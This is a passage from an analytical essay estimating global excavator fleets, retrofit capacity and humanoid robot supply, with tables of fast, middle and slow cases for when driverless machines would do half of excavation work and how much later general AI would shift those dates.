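The number of excavators in use has to be estimated from sales. Off-Highway Research put world sales at about 370,000 in 2016 and expected 461,000 in 2017, according to Construction Briefing's *Excavator sales head for half-million mark* (2017). If 400,000 were sold each year and each lasted 12 years, 4.8 million would be in use, or roughly 5 million. The 12-year life is an assumption, but Frost & Sullivan's *Market Study of Global Construction Machinery Market* (2025) reports that many construction machines in Europe and North America are more than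 ten years old.

Mining uses few machines by comparison. GlobalData estimated that surface mines had 170,766 machines of all types in 2023, equal to about 3% of the estimated number of excavators. Even if all of them became driverless, most of the world's excavators would still have someone in the cab.

Most excavators are also much cheaper than the ones that companies are automating. Excavators sold in 2016 averaged about $97,000 each, for a total of almost $36 billion, whereas Bedrock's chief executive says an excavator often costs $500,000. The break-even rule values autonomy at a fixed amount per hour of digging, so a small excavator that works 500 hours a year can repay only a quarter as much as one that works 2,000. Small excavators may therefore be among the last to be automated, although they affect the automated share of hours less because each one works so few.

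If contractors bought driverless excavators only when old machines wore out, a 12-year machine life would mean replacing about 8% of the fleet a year. On the logistic curve, the driverless share of work grows fastest at 50%, by about 17 percentage points a year if the ratio doubles annually and about 9 if it doubles every two years. Replacement can barely keep up with a doubling every two years, even if nearly every new machine is driverless by then. Faster growth requires retrofits, or driverless machines that work longer hours than the rest.

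The timing of sales matters too. Chinese buyers bought about 270,000 excavators in 2021 but only 90,000 in 2023, according to industry figures reported in *挖掘机销量止跌回升* (李, 2025). Machines from the 2021 boom could easily work into the 2030s. North America also has a large fleet of young machines, according to *Global construction equipment sales are still faltering. When will they recover?* (Construction Briefing, 2025), so many owners there have little reason to buy new ones soon.

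### How fast retrofits could go

At the steepest point of the yearly-doubling curve, the world would automate about 870,000 excavators in a year. If 400,000 of those were new, the other 470,000 would have to be existing machines converted with kits. That is more than 150 times the number of driverless trucks China is adding each year.

Parts probably wouldn't be the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes 7 billion cameras a year. Bedrock puts eight on each excavator. Doing the same for 5 million excavators would take 40 million cameras, or about 0.6% of one year's output. The lidar units and computers might be harder to get.

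Installation wouldn't need a huge workforce either. If a two-person crew could install one kit a day, as Bedrock's advertising suggests, about 2,100 crews could install 470,000 kits a year. If each machine needed two weeks of installation and testing, the same number would take about 21,000 crews, which is a lot but not implausible for a worldwide industry.

The pace so far is much slower. No company has published a comparable figure for excavators, and the nearest public example is Heidelberg Materials' plan for its quarry trucks, which works out at roughly 35 trucks a year. Kit makers also have to adapt their software to many models. EACON had adapted its control system to more than 100 vehicle models by June 2026, but those were all trucks, which steer and brake in similar ways. Excavators differ more from one another, especially in their hydraulics.

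Fewer excavators would need to be converted if the driverless ones worked longer days. If each driverless excavator worked twice as many hours as one with an operator, a third of the fleet could do half of the digging.

### Why robot bodies matter for the rest of the job

Driverless digging can use existing machines, but automating an operator's manual chores requires either redesigned equipment or robots with hands, and very few such robots exist.

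Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Excavator makers sell about 25 times as many machines in a year. The scarcest parts for humanoids are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

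Epoch AI also considers what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. Growth this fast has some historical precedent. In the Second World War, the United States increased tank production more than fourfold a year, though it took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing.

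If every excavator needed its own humanoid helper, the world would need 5 million of them. Making that many would take ten years at 500,000 a year, or less than two years at 3 million a year, provided no other industry bought any. The world would need far fewer if each robot could serve several excavators on the same site.

### A fast, a middle and a slow case

The table applies the formula to three outcomes. In the first, driverless machines do half of the truck loading on large sites. In the second, they do half of all excavator hours worldwide. In the third, half of all excavation jobs need no operator for anything, including inspection, attachments and hoses.

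General AI arrives in 2028 in the fast case, 2032 in the middle case and 2040 in the slow case. The middle date is close to Metaculus's estimate, and the slow date falls between that estimate and the 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers. The other inputs are guesses, informed by the haulage record where possible.

| Outcome | Case | Specialist route (S) | General AI route (G + T) | Validation (V) | Adoption lag (A) | Half of the work |
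|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading on large sites | Fast | 2026 | 2029 | 0 | 7 | 2033 |
| | Middle | 2027 | 2034 | 1 | 14 | 2042 |
| | Slow | 2030 | 2044 | 3 | 28 | 2061 |
| Most excavator hours | Fast | 2031 | 2029 | 1 | 7 | 2037 |
| | Middle | 2038 | 2035 | 2 | 13 | 2050 |
| | Slow | 2050 | 2046 | 4 | 20 | 2070 |
| All of an operator's work | Fast | 2040 | 2031 | 1 | 9 | 2041 |
| | Middle | 2055 | 2039 | 2 | 17 | 2058 |
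| | Slow | 2075 | 2055 | 4 | 28 | 2087 |

For truck loading, the fast case assumes Bedrock's current machines are good enough, while the slow case assumes they need four more years of work. Getting to 1% then takes two years in the fast case, four in the middle case and eight in the slow case. After that, the ratio doubles every nine months, 18 months or three years, respectively. The fast case matches the growth of China's driverless fleet. In the slow case, validation and adoption together take 31 years, as long as haulage would take from its first tests in 2005 if it reached half in 2036.

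The adoption lag for most excavator hours starts at 1% because automation on large sites would already account for the first percent. If truck loading on large sites makes up a tenth of all excavator hours, automated loading there reaches 1% of the total within about a year of the more versatile machines being ready. From there the ratio doubles every one, two or three years.

For an operator's whole job, the transfer delay is longer (three, seven or 15 years) because somebody has to develop and build the hands as well as the software. The adoption lag again includes the slow climb to 1%, since these would be new machines.

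### What happens if general AI comes five years later

Delaying general AI by five years has a different effect on each outcome.

| Outcome | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading on large sites | 2033 (no change) | 2042 (no change) | 2061 (no change) |
| Most excavator hours | 2039 (2 years later) | 2053 (3 years later) | 2074 (4 years later) |
| All of an operator's work | 2046 (5 years later) | 2063 (5 years later) | 2092 (5 years later) |

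The date for automating truck loading doesn't move, because specialist engineering achieves it first in every case. The date for most excavator hours moves by less than five years, because specialist engineering becomes the faster route once general AI is late enough. Automating an operator's whole job depends entirely on general AI in these cases, so its date moves by as much as the date for general AI does.

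If general AI arrives five years earlier than assumed in the middle case, the date for truck loading still doesn't change, but the other two dates move five years earlier, to 2045 and 2053.

These results depend heavily on the guesses for the specialist route. The date for most excavator hours would slip by the full five years too if specialist systems never manage trenching around buried pipes, but it would not slip at all if Bedrock's approach soon extends to nearly all digging.

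The pace of adoption can matter more than the date of general AI. If the ratio doubled every three years instead of every two in the middle case, driverless machines would reach half of all excavator hours in about 2057 instead of 2050. That seven-year delay is longer than the three-year delay that would result from general AI arriving five years later. A good measurement of how quickly driverless excavators are spreading would therefore be at least as useful to a contractor or an apprentice as a better AI forecast.

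### How AI could shorten the delays themselves

The cases so far assume that general AI changes the date when capable machines exist but not the delays that follow. That is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that could do an engineer's job could also speed up engineering, testing and manufacturing.

The transfer delay is the easiest to shorten, since much of it is programming and simulation. Experience with one machine can also help with the next. EACON says it can adapt its software to a heavier, rigid type of mining truck much more easily by reusing data from its large fleet of lighter trucks. If reusing data also worked between excavators of different sizes, the tenth model would take much less time than the first.

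Validation is harder to speed up because some of the evidence has to come from real sites. Ten thousand excavators would log the three million accident-free hours in about eight weeks, compared with 15 years for a hundred. But regulators and customers would have to allow ten thousand machines onto sites before they had that evidence, so the fleet would probably have to grow in stages.

AI-run manufacturing could remove the limits on supply. Epoch AI's estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They also leave out robots that help build more robots, which Epoch AI expects to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. If the economy's machinery doubled every year, as in Binder's calculation, excavators would be cheap enough that owners might scrap old ones long before they wore out.

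If AI halved every delay after its own arrival, the middle case would reach half of all excavator hours in 2041 instead of 2050, and half of all jobs with no operator in 2045 instead of 2058. Most of that gain comes from faster adoption, with the ratio doubling every year instead of every two years. China's mining truck sales have matched that pace, but with government encouragement and customers who buy trucks by the hundred. A contractor with two excavators and a good operator may see no reason to automate quickly.
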